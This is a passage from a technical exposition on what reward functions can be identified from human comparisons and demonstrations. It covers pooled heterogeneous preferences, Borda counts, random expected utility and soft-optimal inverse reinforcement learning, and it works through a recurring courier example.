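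The second axiom also requires that a fragment have no permanent effect on the future the judge imagines. How often each state occurs in the long run can't depend on where the judge starts imagining. The theorem may therefore not apply to a judge who thinks that one fragment permanently wrecks the courier's only van.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the approach with two simulated judges on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The judges compared short fragments that ended in different states. For each judge, the average error in the estimated rewards fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons. This is a large number for 25 unknown rewards, and about eight times as many as in the human study. Learning was even slower with larger expectations,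 and faster when all fragments ended in the same state. The test shows that the method can separate goals from beliefs when judges follow the model exactly, as these did, but it doesn't show that the method can do so with people's answers.

An observer who assumes bootstrapped return is also safe if the judge scores partial return, because partial return is bootstrapped return with $V$ equal to 0 everywhere. But an observer who assumes partial return can be wrong if the judge scores bootstrapped return. Suppose one action has reward 0 and leads to a state that the judge values at 1, while another has reward 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The judge prefers the first action, so the observer may wrongly infer that it has the higher reward. If the judge scores regret with mistaken beliefs, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover the goal.

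This last failure depends on what exactly the judge gets wrong. Marklund and Van Roy's version of regret scores an action by where the judge thinks it leads, even if the fragment shows it leading somewhere else. A judge who pays attention to the outcome would score the change in expected return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma^n V(s_n)-V(s_0).$$

This is the partial return under a reward shaped with $\Phi = V$, and shaping preserves the optimal policies even if $V$ is wrong. The judge who thinks the careful road is closed scores the step to the shop −1.1, going directly home 0, and the careful road 2, because it turns out better than expected. An observer who treats these scores as rewards gets −1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.7 for the trip via the shop and 0 for the direct road, which is the right order and gap. The judge's mistake doesn't mislead the observer here, provided that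 the fragments vary enough in length to determine the constant.

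## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

The models so far describe one person's comparisons, but in practice comparisons usually come from many people, and the observer often doesn't know who gave which answer. For example, a depot choosing one kind of vehicle for all its couriers might ask each of them to compare the bicycle with the scooter. If 60 per cent prefer the bicycle by 1 unit of utility and 40 per cent prefer the scooter by 3, the scooter has the higher mean utility, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But if the couriers answer without noise, 60 per cent of the answers favour the bicycle, and a single logit reward fitted to these answers puts the bicycle ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The answers would be the same if the scooter's supporters preferred it by 0.1 or by 300.

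*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case where this does harm. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most customers slightly and badly hurts those who need the money.

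### Mean utility

Noise in the answers helps a little. If every courier follows the logit model with $\beta = 1$, the bicycle's supporters choose it 73 times in 100 and the scooter's supporters choose it only 5 times. The bicycle's pooled share is 46 per cent, so the scooter correctly ranks higher.

This stops working when preferences are strong, because the logit curve flattens near 0 and 1. If one group prefers the bicycle by 3 and the other prefers the scooter by 10, the pooled share for the bicycle is 57 per cent, although mean utility favours the scooter by 2.2. A depot whose couriers all prefer the bicycle by 0.29 would also produce 57 per cent, although it should buy the bicycle and the first depot should buy the scooter.

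Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with at least two options and two types of people, no method can learn the ranking by mean utility from anonymous comparisons, for any continuous link function. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out an exception in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the link function is linear, the average choice probability depends only on the average utility difference. Because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, this exception requires that nobody's preference is strong enough to reach either limit.

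What a single fitted reward does rank by is the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other options. The usual training loss is smallest when the fitted reward $r$ reproduces this average for every option $a$:

$$\sum_b D(b)\,P(a \text{ over } b) = \sum_b D(b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Here $D(b)$ is how often option $b$ appears in the comparisons. The right side rises with $r(a)$, so options with higher Borda counts get higher rewards.

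The ranking therefore depends on which comparisons the observer collects. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, with their three answers relabelled as vehicles, half the couriers value the bicycle, scooter and van at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. The scooter has the highest mean value. It also gets the highest fitted reward if the van makes up 2 per cent of the options compared, but at 4 per cent the bicycle does, however much data there is. Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appears could reorder the options in 306 of 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar risk for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer and so change the mix of options.

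A single reward can also favour a compromise that nobody likes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled comparisons produced lukewarm coffee. When the comparisons came from one simulated person who liked both, this kind of training recovered both preferences. Dumoulin and colleagues also separated the two people without knowing who gave which answer, but the same approach failed in a larger test with sentences of different lengths.

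### Recovering the mean

Shirali and colleagues propose several remedies, all of which need some information about who answered. The most exact one has a representative of every type answer the same question and uses only the unanimous results. Suppose three of the bicycle's supporters and two of the scooter's compare the vehicles independently, with the original preferences of 1 and 3 and logit noise. The odds that all five choose the bicycle, relative to all five choosing the scooter, are the product of their individual odds:

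$$e^{1}\cdot e^{1}\cdot e^{1}\cdot e^{-3}\cdot e^{-3} = e^{-3}.$$

Dividing the exponent by five gives −0.6, which is exactly the mean difference. However, the five agree less than 2 per cent of the time, so the observer discards almost all the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train a policy directly on such labels cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of people, any such loss function that finds the right policy has to ignore every question on which people disagree.

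A less demanding remedy is to link pairs of answers from the same person. The linked pairs show how much preferences vary between people, and the observer can use this variation to approximately correct the fitted reward. The observer can also fit a separate reward function for each type and average them. This uses all the data, but requires knowing the types and training a model for each.

In a test with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons agreed with the true mean on 89.6 per cent of test cases. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9 per cent. The researchers redrew the simulated labels until they were unanimous, which is easy in a simulation but would be expensive with people.

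Halpern and colleagues also report how much mean utility an observer can lose by relying on anonymous comparisons. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, people follow the logit model, and each person makes one comparison. For large $\beta$, every rule for picking an option has cases in which the best achievable mean utility is about $\beta/2$ times the mean the rule attains. If the rule picks the option with the highest Borda count, this ratio can be about $\beta$ or more. The loss grows with $\beta$ because nearly noiseless choices reveal little about how much people care.

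### The distribution of rankings

Pairwise comparisons also fail to show how many couriers hold each ranking of the vehicles. In one depot, half the couriers rank the bicycle first, the scooter second and the van third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, half rank the bicycle first, the van second and the scooter third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50 in both depots. Letting the couriers choose from all three vehicles would tell the depots apart, because nobody in the first would take the scooter and nobody in the second would take the van.

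With four options, even choices from every set can fail to identify the distribution of rankings. Suppose one depot is split evenly between the rankings abcd and badc, and another between abdc and bacd. In both, a and b are each chosen half the time when they are offered together, either of them always beats c and d, and c and d split evenly when offered alone. The second depot's rankings are the first's with the lower halves swapped. Peter Fishburn gave an example of this kind in 1998, and Turansick (2021) shows that such swaps are essentially the only way two distributions of rankings can produce the same choices.

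The observer can rule out such swaps by assuming that certain rankings don't occur. But Chambers and Turansick prove in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (2025) that as the number of options grows, the share of all rankings that a model can allow while ruling out these swaps tends to zero.

Tracking each person's comparisons works better than pooling them because it shows which choices go together. In the first depot, couriers who take a over b also take c over d, while in the second, couriers who take a over b take d over c. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person, or one choice each from three options, can identify the distribution of preferences under further assumptions about the form of people's utilities.

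### Random expected utility

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice frequencies identify the distribution of preferences if the options are lotteries and everyone ranks them by expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose all couriers rank the bicycle over the scooter over the van, but differ in how much they like the scooter. We can set each courier's utility to 1 for the bicycle and 0 for the van, and call the scooter's utility $u$. A lottery that gives the bicycle with probability $t$ and the van otherwise has expected utility $t$, so a courier prefers the scooter to the lottery exactly when $u > t$. The share who take the scooter is therefore the share with $u$ above $t$, and varying $t$ reveals the whole distribution of $u$.

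With more vehicles, each courier has several such numbers. Choices between lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of these numbers, and by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, those distributions determine the numbers' joint distribution.

Lotteries also solve the problem of swapped rankings. The observer can offer each courier a choice of four coin flips: between a and c, a and d, b and c, or b and d. A courier who maximizes expected utility picks the flip between a and c exactly when they prefer a to b and c to d, so one choice reveals two preferences of the same person. In the depot where the rankings are abcd and badc, half the couriers choose a-c and half choose b-d, while in the other depot half choose a-d and half choose b-c.

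Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem assumes that people follow expected utility, which implies that mixing two options with the same third one never changes which is better. People violate this in well-known experiments, such as the Allais paradox. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, shows that identification can fail under a weaker assumption, betweenness, which requires only that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. The counterexample again swaps the lower parts of two preferences. Lin also constructs a population in which nobody follows expected utility, but individual departures cancel out, so the choice frequencies exactly match those of a population in which everyone does. Choice frequencies alone therefore can't confirm that people follow expected utility.

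Lin's 2026 results show that choices still identify the distribution under some departures from expected utility. If prizes are amounts of money and everyone prefers more, this holds for disappointment aversion, which adds one number for how a person weighs outcomes that are better or worse than the lottery as a whole. Under weighted utility, where each prize has its own weight as well as its utility, choices identify the distribution with three prizes but not with four or more. Records of several choices by the same person again help. Lin's earlier paper proves that these joint choices, taken across all sets of options, always identify the distribution, and that for weighted utility with three prizes, joint choices from three pairs are enough.

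### What disagreement consists of

All of these models treat each person's preferences as either fixed or noisy in a known way. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what anonymous answers reveal without such assumptions. They let a person prefer either option or neither on each occasion. When people have to choose anyway, those without a preference toss a fair coin. All four depots below then produce the 60 per cent from the opening example:

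| Couriers | Same courier gives a different answer when asked again | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Each prefers the bicycle 60% of the time and the scooter 40% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always prefer the bicycle and 40% always the scooter | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer the bicycle and 80% are always indifferent | 40% | 80% |
| Each prefers the bicycle 20% of the time and is indifferent 80% | 48% | 80% |

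The depots call for different decisions because the couriers in the second want different vehicles, while most of those in the fourth don't mind on most mornings. We can measure persistent disagreement by scoring a preference for the bicycle as 1, one for the scooter as −1 and indifference as 0, averaging each courier's scores over time, and taking the variance $\tau$ of these averages across couriers. Their mean is 0.2 in all four depots, and forced, anonymous answers identify only this mean. When 60 per cent of answers favour the bicycle, $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.96, and the share of indifference anything from 0 to 80 per cent.

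Repeated questions identify $\tau$ because $\tau$ is twice the difference between how often two different couriers disagree and how often one courier disagrees with themselves. Two couriers disagree 48 per cent of the time in every depot, so $\tau$ is 0, 0.96, 0.16 and 0 from the top to the bottom of the table. An option to abstain identifies the share of indifference. The observer needs both, because they can't distinguish the first depot from the fourth with repeated questions alone, or the third from the fourth with abstentions alone.

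These results assume that repeated answers are independent once we know the person's type. A courier who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will look more decided than they are. The results also don't explain why disagreement persists. Saravanan and colleagues note that it may come from different values or different readings of the question, and that abstaining may mean a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare. They tested their method only on synthetic data that satisfied its assumptions.

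*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. It lists unstable answers to repeated questions as a sign of this, and recommends excluding such answers or giving them less weight. The first depot shows a risk in relying on this sign alone, because its couriers often change their answers but have a definite preference every time.

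Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without repeated questions by fitting a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single score. They used data in which some raters had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two aims, and penalising answers with uncertain scores made the reward model less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The fitted distributions can be a useful warning, but because the labels were anonymous and binary, the method relies on the model's assumptions to separate disagreement from other noise.

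### Comparing intensities between people

The calculations of mean utility above also assume that one courier's unit of utility counts as much as another's. We can't check this from choices, because each person's utility has its own free scale. If we multiply the utilities and noise of the bicycle's supporters by 3, no courier chooses differently. But both groups now prefer their vehicle by 3 units, and the bicycle, rather than the scooter, has the higher mean utility, by 0.6. The problem remains even if the observer knows everything about each courier's choices, as under random expected utility.

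Each person's free constant doesn't affect the ranking by mean reward, since it shifts every vehicle's mean equally. It would affect a ranking by how the worst-off courier fares. Shirali and colleagues use this difference to argue for the mean. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Their proof assumes a known link function, which fixes the scale of each person's reward.

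But this convention measures utility in units of each person's own noise, so a courier who chooses carefully gets more weight than one who chooses carelessly, even if both care equally about the outcome. Another convention sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1. This is harmless in the proof about random expected utility, where it only labels preferences. When utilities are averaged, however, it counts a courier who barely cares as much as one who cares a great deal, and with two vehicles the one most couriers prefer always has the higher average.

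Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to state amounts of money, which provide a common unit. But a dollar is usually worth more to a poor person, so low-income students might state small amounts for information about the Pell Grant even if they need the information badly. People also have a reason to exaggerate if they know their amounts will be averaged. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary comparisons create a similar incentive to misreport.

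*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends mean utility with a theorem that derives it from widely accepted axioms. It acknowledges that the theorem concerns utilities for lotteries, while its own utilities are for definite outcomes.

One can also avoid comparing how strongly people hold their preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which are random mixtures of options that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise votes. Anonymous comparisons are enough to calculate these lotteries, and in the worst-case analysis above the lotteries lose about as little mean utility as any rule can. But if one option beats every other by majority vote, the mixture consists of that option alone, so the depot would buy bicycles however strongly the minority preferred scooters.

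Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people. If the depot can afford both vehicles, it can let each courier choose and needs no comparison between them. Shirali and colleagues point out that letting each user choose isn't always desirable for a language model, for example when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

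## Demonstrations in one environment

An observer can also infer the reward function without asking anyone questions, by watching the routes a single courier takes in a single town. We assume that the observer knows the town and the discount rate, and has watched long enough to know the courier's policy exactly. How much the observer can infer then depends on how the courier chooses actions based on rewards.

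### An optimal demonstrator

Suppose first that the courier always takes the best route. Then in every state the chosen action has an action value at least as high as that of any alternative. Ng and Russell turned this condition into an inequality in the rewards alone. They let the reward depend only on the state, so that a vector $R$ can list it with one entry per state. Let $P_*$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes the observed action in every state, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes action $a$ instead. The values under the observed policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_* V$, so $V = (I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}R$. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so only the value of the next state matters, and the observed policy is optimal exactly when

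$$(P_* - P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the inequality holds whatever the courier does. It also holds for any reward that is the same in all states. An observer who finds a reward function that satisfies the inequality has therefore learned very little.

Ng and Russell responded by selecting the reward function that satisfies the inequality and makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule needs a limit on the size of the rewards, and the limit largely determines the answer. If we apply the rule to the courier's four steps and keep every reward between −3 and 3, it assigns 3 to the two steps the courier takes and −3 to the other two, no matter how close the courier's decisions were.

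The zero reward drops out if the observer can assume that the courier takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action that the courier never takes must then be strictly worse, whereas under a zero reward all actions are optimal and the courier would use them all. With this assumption, Skalse and colleagues describe the remaining reward functions exactly. A reward function $R'$ has the same optimal actions as $R$ if and only if some function $\Psi$ of states, with value 0 at terminal states, satisfies

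$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr] \;\le\; \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R$ and strict inequality for all others.

This holds because the maximum of the left side over actions in each state equals $\Psi(s)$. That equation defines the optimal value function under $R'$ and has only one solution, so $\Psi$ is that value function and the optimal actions are those for which equality holds. To construct a reward function that satisfies the condition, one can choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that equality holds, and give every other action any reward low enough that the left side is less than $\Psi(s)$.

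For the courier, four rewards pass this test whenever

$$r_{\text{careful}} > r_{\text{careless}} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{shop}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{careful}} > r_{\text{direct}}.$$

The true rewards satisfy both conditions, but so do rewards of −100 for going directly home, 0 for the step to the shop, 0 for the careful road and −0.01 for the careless one. The observer learns only that the four rewards satisfy these two conditions, so all four can still vary.

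An optimal courier may also leave parts of the town unvisited. If the direct road were worth 5, the courier would always take it, and the observer would never see a choice at the shop. The rewards there could then have any values, as long as the reward for the step to the shop was low enough to make every trip through it worth less than 5.

### A soft-optimal demonstrator

A courier who sometimes takes the worse road reveals more. A soft-optimal agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus at each step, equal to $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its choice,

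$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent always does the same thing and largest when it takes all actions equally often. The soft value $V(s)$ is the highest total, including bonuses, that the agent can expect from state $s$. If $R(s,a)$ is the reward averaged over next states, the soft action value is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

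and the agent's best policy and its soft value are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,[Q(s,a)-V(s)]}, \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the policy and rearranging gives the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

An observer who knows $\beta$ knows everything on the right side except $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about $V$. Replacing $V$ in the equation with any function $v$ of states gives exactly one reward function, which produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its soft value.

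To check this, define the reward by the equation with $v$ in place of $V$. Then $R(s,a)$ plus the discounted average of $v$ over next states equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Putting this into the formula for the soft value gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta v(s)} = v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines the soft value. The equation has no other solution. If two solutions differed by $d$ in the state where they are furthest apart, discounting would keep the right sides of their equations within $\gamma d$ of each other, and $d \le \gamma d$ is possible only if $d = 0$. Hence $v$ is the soft value, and the policy formula returns the observed $\pi$.

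Replacing $V$ with $v$ amounts to potential shaping with $\Phi = V - v$, averaged over next states. Shaping therefore accounts for all of the ambiguity in these average rewards when the demonstrator is soft-optimal and $\beta$ is known, whereas it accounted for only part of the ambiguity when the demonstrator was optimal.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. An environment with $n$ states and $k$ actions in each has $nk$ average rewards. The policy's action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and leaves $n$ free, one for each state. With 100 states and 10 actions, it supplies 900 numbers for 1,000 unknowns. A terminal state adds no free number, because its value is 0.

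If the observer doesn't know $\beta$, there is one more free number. Multiplying the equation for $Q$ by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta Q(s,a) = \beta R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s',a')},$$

in which $\beta$ and the reward occur only as the product $\beta R$. The policy depends only on $\beta Q$, so it too depends only on this product. This is the problem of scale from the choice of vehicles, and looking ahead does nothing to solve it.

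### Two log-odds for four rewards

Let $\beta = 1$. At home there is nothing left to choose, so the courier receives no bonus there and the value of home stays at 0. The shop has soft value

$$V(\text{shop}) = \ln(e^{3}+e^{1}) = 3.127,$$

and the courier takes the careful road with probability $e^{3-3.127} = 0.881$. At the start, going to the shop has a soft action value of 0.9 × 3.127 = 2.814, against 2 for going directly home. The courier therefore visits the shop with probability 0.693, and the start has soft value 3.181.

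The two probabilities give the observer two log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.881}{0.119} = 2 = r_{\text{careful}} - r_{\text{careless}}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.693}{0.307} = 0.814 = r_{\text{shop}} + 0.9\,V(\text{shop}) - r_{\text{direct}}.$$

The soft value of the shop exceeds the reward of the careful road by $-\ln 0.881 = 0.127$, which the observer can calculate from the policy. Subtracting 0.9 × 0.127 from the second log-odds gives

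$$r_{\text{shop}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{careful}} - r_{\text{direct}} = 0.7.$$

These two equations match the ones the observer obtained earlier from noisy comparisons of full trips. In a town with one start and no chance events, unlimited observation of a soft-optimal courier is exactly as informative as those comparisons.

By Cao and colleagues' theorem, every reward function that fits has the form

$$\begin{aligned} r_{\text{direct}} &= v(\text{start}) - 1.181, & r_{\text{shop}} &= v(\text{start}) - 0.9\,v(\text{shop}) - 0.367,\\ r_{\text{careful}} &= v(\text{shop}) - 0.127, & r_{\text{careless}} &= v(\text{shop}) - 2.127. \end{aligned}$$

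Using the true soft values, 3.181 and 3.127, gives the true rewards. Lowering $v(\text{shop})$ by 3 gives 2, 2.7, 0 and −2, the shaped rewards from the first section.

Some methods instead assume a Boltzmann-rational courier, who also chooses with logit probabilities but bases them on the ordinary optimal action values, as if all later choices would be perfect. At the start, these values are 2.7 and 2, so the courier visits the shop with probability 0.668. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy leaves the same transformations free. But an observer who wrongly took this courier to be soft-optimal would put the gap between the careful trip and the direct one at 0.59 instead of 0.7.

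### The same model in economics

In dynamic discrete choice, random payoff shocks replace the entropy bonus. The courier sees the shocks before choosing, but the observer never sees them. At the shop, the courier takes the careful road if $3 + \varepsilon_1$ is larger than $1 + \varepsilon_2$, and the other road if it is smaller. If the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero, the choice is logit, as with the vehicles, and the courier takes the careful road with probability 0.881.

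The values are also equal. The soft-optimal courier earns an average reward of 0.881 × 3 + 0.119 × 1 = 2.762 at the shop and an entropy bonus of 0.365, for a total of 3.127. For the economist's courier, the expected size of the larger total is also $\ln(e^3+e^1) = 3.127$. Here the extra 0.365 is the average shock on the road the courier takes, which is positive because the courier tends to take each road on mornings when its shock is favourable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, extends this calculation to any number of actions and states.

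The two models interpret the careless trips differently. In the economist's model, the road the courier took on those mornings really was better, while in the other model the courier gives up some reward for variety. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a third interpretation, by Matejka and McKay in 2015, in which entropy measures the effort of gathering information before a choice, but that model covers only a single choice. The interpretation affects how well off we judge the courier to be, but not which rewards fit the observed routes.

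Economists therefore reached the same result about identification, and did so earlier. Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are in general not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much the data leave undetermined. They allow shocks with any known continuous distribution, because Hotz and Miller had shown in 1993 that choice probabilities then determine the differences in value between actions. If the researcher fixes the discount rate, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. If the researcher fixes any of these three differently, another set of payoffs fits equally well.

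Magnac and Thesmar also ask what the data can still identify when the researcher fixes the discount rate and the shocks but assumes nothing about the reference action. The data then identify the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes some other action now and the reference action at the next step. In the second, the agent takes the reference action both times. Under both plans, the agent behaves optimally afterward. If the courier's reference actions are going directly home and taking the careful road, the first plan is the careful trip and the second is the direct one. The difference between them is the 0.7 calculated above.

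If an agent doesn't look ahead, this difference is the gap between the immediate rewards of two actions in the same state. When the agent looks ahead, the difference is between sums of rewards over several steps, so the observer may not know which action has the higher immediate reward. For example, the courier goes to the shop more than twice as often as directly home, although the step to the shop has reward 0 and going home has reward 2.

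### Normalisation

Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by fixing the payoff of one action in every state, often at 0. Kang proves that this is enough. Suppose action $a_s$ has reward 0 in state $s$, and $\beta = 1$. The equation for the reward then becomes

$$V(s) = -\ln\pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows every quantity in this equation except $V$, and the equation has a single solution by the same discounting argument as before. Once the observer has $V$, the earlier equation gives the rewards of all the other actions.

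For example, let the reference actions be the direct road at the start and the careless road at the shop. Both lead home, where the value is 0, so the shop has value $-\ln 0.119 = 2.127$ and the start has value $-\ln 0.307 = 1.181$. The step to the shop therefore has reward 1.181 − 0.367 − 0.9 × 2.127 = −1.1.

The table compares this normalisation with others. All five sets of rewards produce the same policy.

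| What the observer fixes | Directly home | Step to the shop | Careful road | Careless road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the true rewards) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Direct and careful roads at 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −2 |
| Direct and careless roads at 0 | 0 | −1.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| Soft value 0 in every state | −1.181 | −0.367 | −0.127 | −2.127 |

Kang calls the choice of a reference action a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences between actions. This is true of the fit, but the choice assumes more than it would for vehicles. Setting one vehicle's utility to 0 uses up a single free constant, whereas setting one action to 0 in every state assumes that all the reference actions are worth the same, and the courier's aren't. The error then ends up in other steps, so the step to the shop looks pleasant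 in the second row and unpleasant in the third.

The approach is better justified when researchers know something about the reference action, such as that it is an outside option that plausibly gives zero reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* generalises the approach by having the researcher pick a reference policy and fix the average reward under that policy in each state. A reference policy that always takes the same action gives the economists' normalisation, and one that takes all actions equally often makes the rewards in each state sum to a fixed number. If separate records show the rewards people received under the reference policy, the researcher can use those measured averages instead of assuming them.

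The simplest choice, shown in the last row of the table, is to set $v$ to 0 everywhere. This leaves $R(s,a) = \ln\pi(a \mid s)$, so the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it in that state. The same paper proves that this reward function preserves the difference in expected return between any two policies, including policies that the agent never followed, as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same. Under this reward function, the courier's three trips return −1.181, −0.481 and −2.281, each 3.181 below the true return. Normalisation is therefore unnecessary if the only goal is to measure how much better one policy is than another in the same town.

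These log-policy rewards contain no information beyond the policy itself. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that fitting a reward of this form to demonstrations is equivalent to fitting a policy to them directly. An agent with these rewards would behave the same way under any discount rate, because its future is always worth 0. This suggests that an unknown discount rate is hard to infer from behaviour.

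### Redistribution between next states

The theorem of Cao and colleagues concerns the average reward of each action. If the reward also depends on the next state, and that state is random, demonstrations leave more undetermined about the reward function.

The bridge in the earlier example is open half the time, and is worth 3 when open and 0 when closed. A courier who must choose before knowing whether it is open cares only about the average, 1.5. The courier would make the same choices if the open and closed rewards were 1.5 and 1.5, 0 and 3, or 103 and −100. The observer sees how each crossing turns out, but the courier has already decided by then, so seeing the outcome doesn't help the observer infer its reward.

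Skalse and colleagues call this $S'$-redistribution. It covers any change from $R$ to $R'$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,R'(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

If an action can lead to $m$ different states, the condition fixes one average and leaves $m-1$ rewards free. It also allows any change to the reward of an impossible step, which has no weight in the average.

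They prove that a soft-optimal policy with known $\beta$ identifies the reward up to exactly potential shaping and redistribution. The proof uses the soft action values, which the policy determines up to a constant in each state. These constants correspond to shaping. Each action value determines only the average reward of its action, so redistribution is the only freedom left once the action values are known. If the observer has only the agent's trajectories, the rewards of unreachable steps are also undetermined. A soft-optimal agent takes each action some of the time, so unlike the optimal courier who never went to the shop, it eventually visits every state it can reach.

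Cao and colleagues, like most economists, assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which rules out redistribution. This assumption makes no difference while the environment stays the same, but it matters when the odds change. A bridge that is open nine times in ten would be worth 2.7 with the first pair of rewards and 1.5 with the second. Comparisons between crossings that went well and crossings that went badly would distinguish the two pairs.

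### Rewards that depend only on the state

A stronger assumption is that the reward depends only on the state the agent is in. Two actions in the same state then earn the same immediate reward, so any difference in how often the agent takes them must come from the states they lead to. When transitions are deterministic and $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of two actions equal $\gamma$ times the difference between the values of the next states.

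If rewards depended only on the state, the courier would take each road from the shop half the time, because both lead home. Instead, the courier takes the careful road on 88 per cent of visits. Observed behaviour can therefore refute the assumption of a state-only reward, but it can never refute the choice of a reference action. Cao and colleagues test the assumption with a system of equations that has one equation for each state and action but only one unknown for each state. If the system has no solution, no state-only reward fits. They suggest that one could then use the values that come closest to solving it, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

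Consider a second courier, who works day after day in a town with a depot, a shop and a home. From the depot the courier can go to the shop or home, from the shop home or back to the depot, and from home only to the depot. Suppose the courier chooses the shop on 60 per cent of departures from the depot, and home on 70 per cent of departures from the shop. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$V(\text{shop}) - V(\text{home}) = \frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{0.9} = 0.451, \qquad V(\text{home}) - V(\text{depot}) = \frac{\ln(0.7/0.3)}{0.9} = 0.941.$$

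The three values are now known up to a constant added to all of them, and the equation for the reward gives the rest. If being at the depot is worth 0, being at the shop is worth 1.95 and being at home is worth 2.71.

This worked because the choices link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can move to either one in a single step from some state. Cao and colleagues prove that in an environment without chance, state-only rewards are identified up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. Suppose the second courier could no longer return from the shop to the depot. Home would then lead only to the depot, and nowhere else would lead there, so the courier would never choose between the depot and another place. Raising the reward at home by 0.9 and lowering the reward at the depot by 1 would leave the courier's behaviour unchanged, because the loss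 always comes one step after the gain and discounting reduces it to 0.9.

The requirement is stricter when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one bus always goes to the middle stop of a line, while another goes to either end with equal probability. The courier's choice between them shows how the middle compares with the average of the two ends, but not how the ends compare with each other. Cao and colleagues show that the rule about links still holds if every state offers at least as many genuinely different actions as possible next states. This example doesn't meet that condition, because the courier has two actions and three possible next states.

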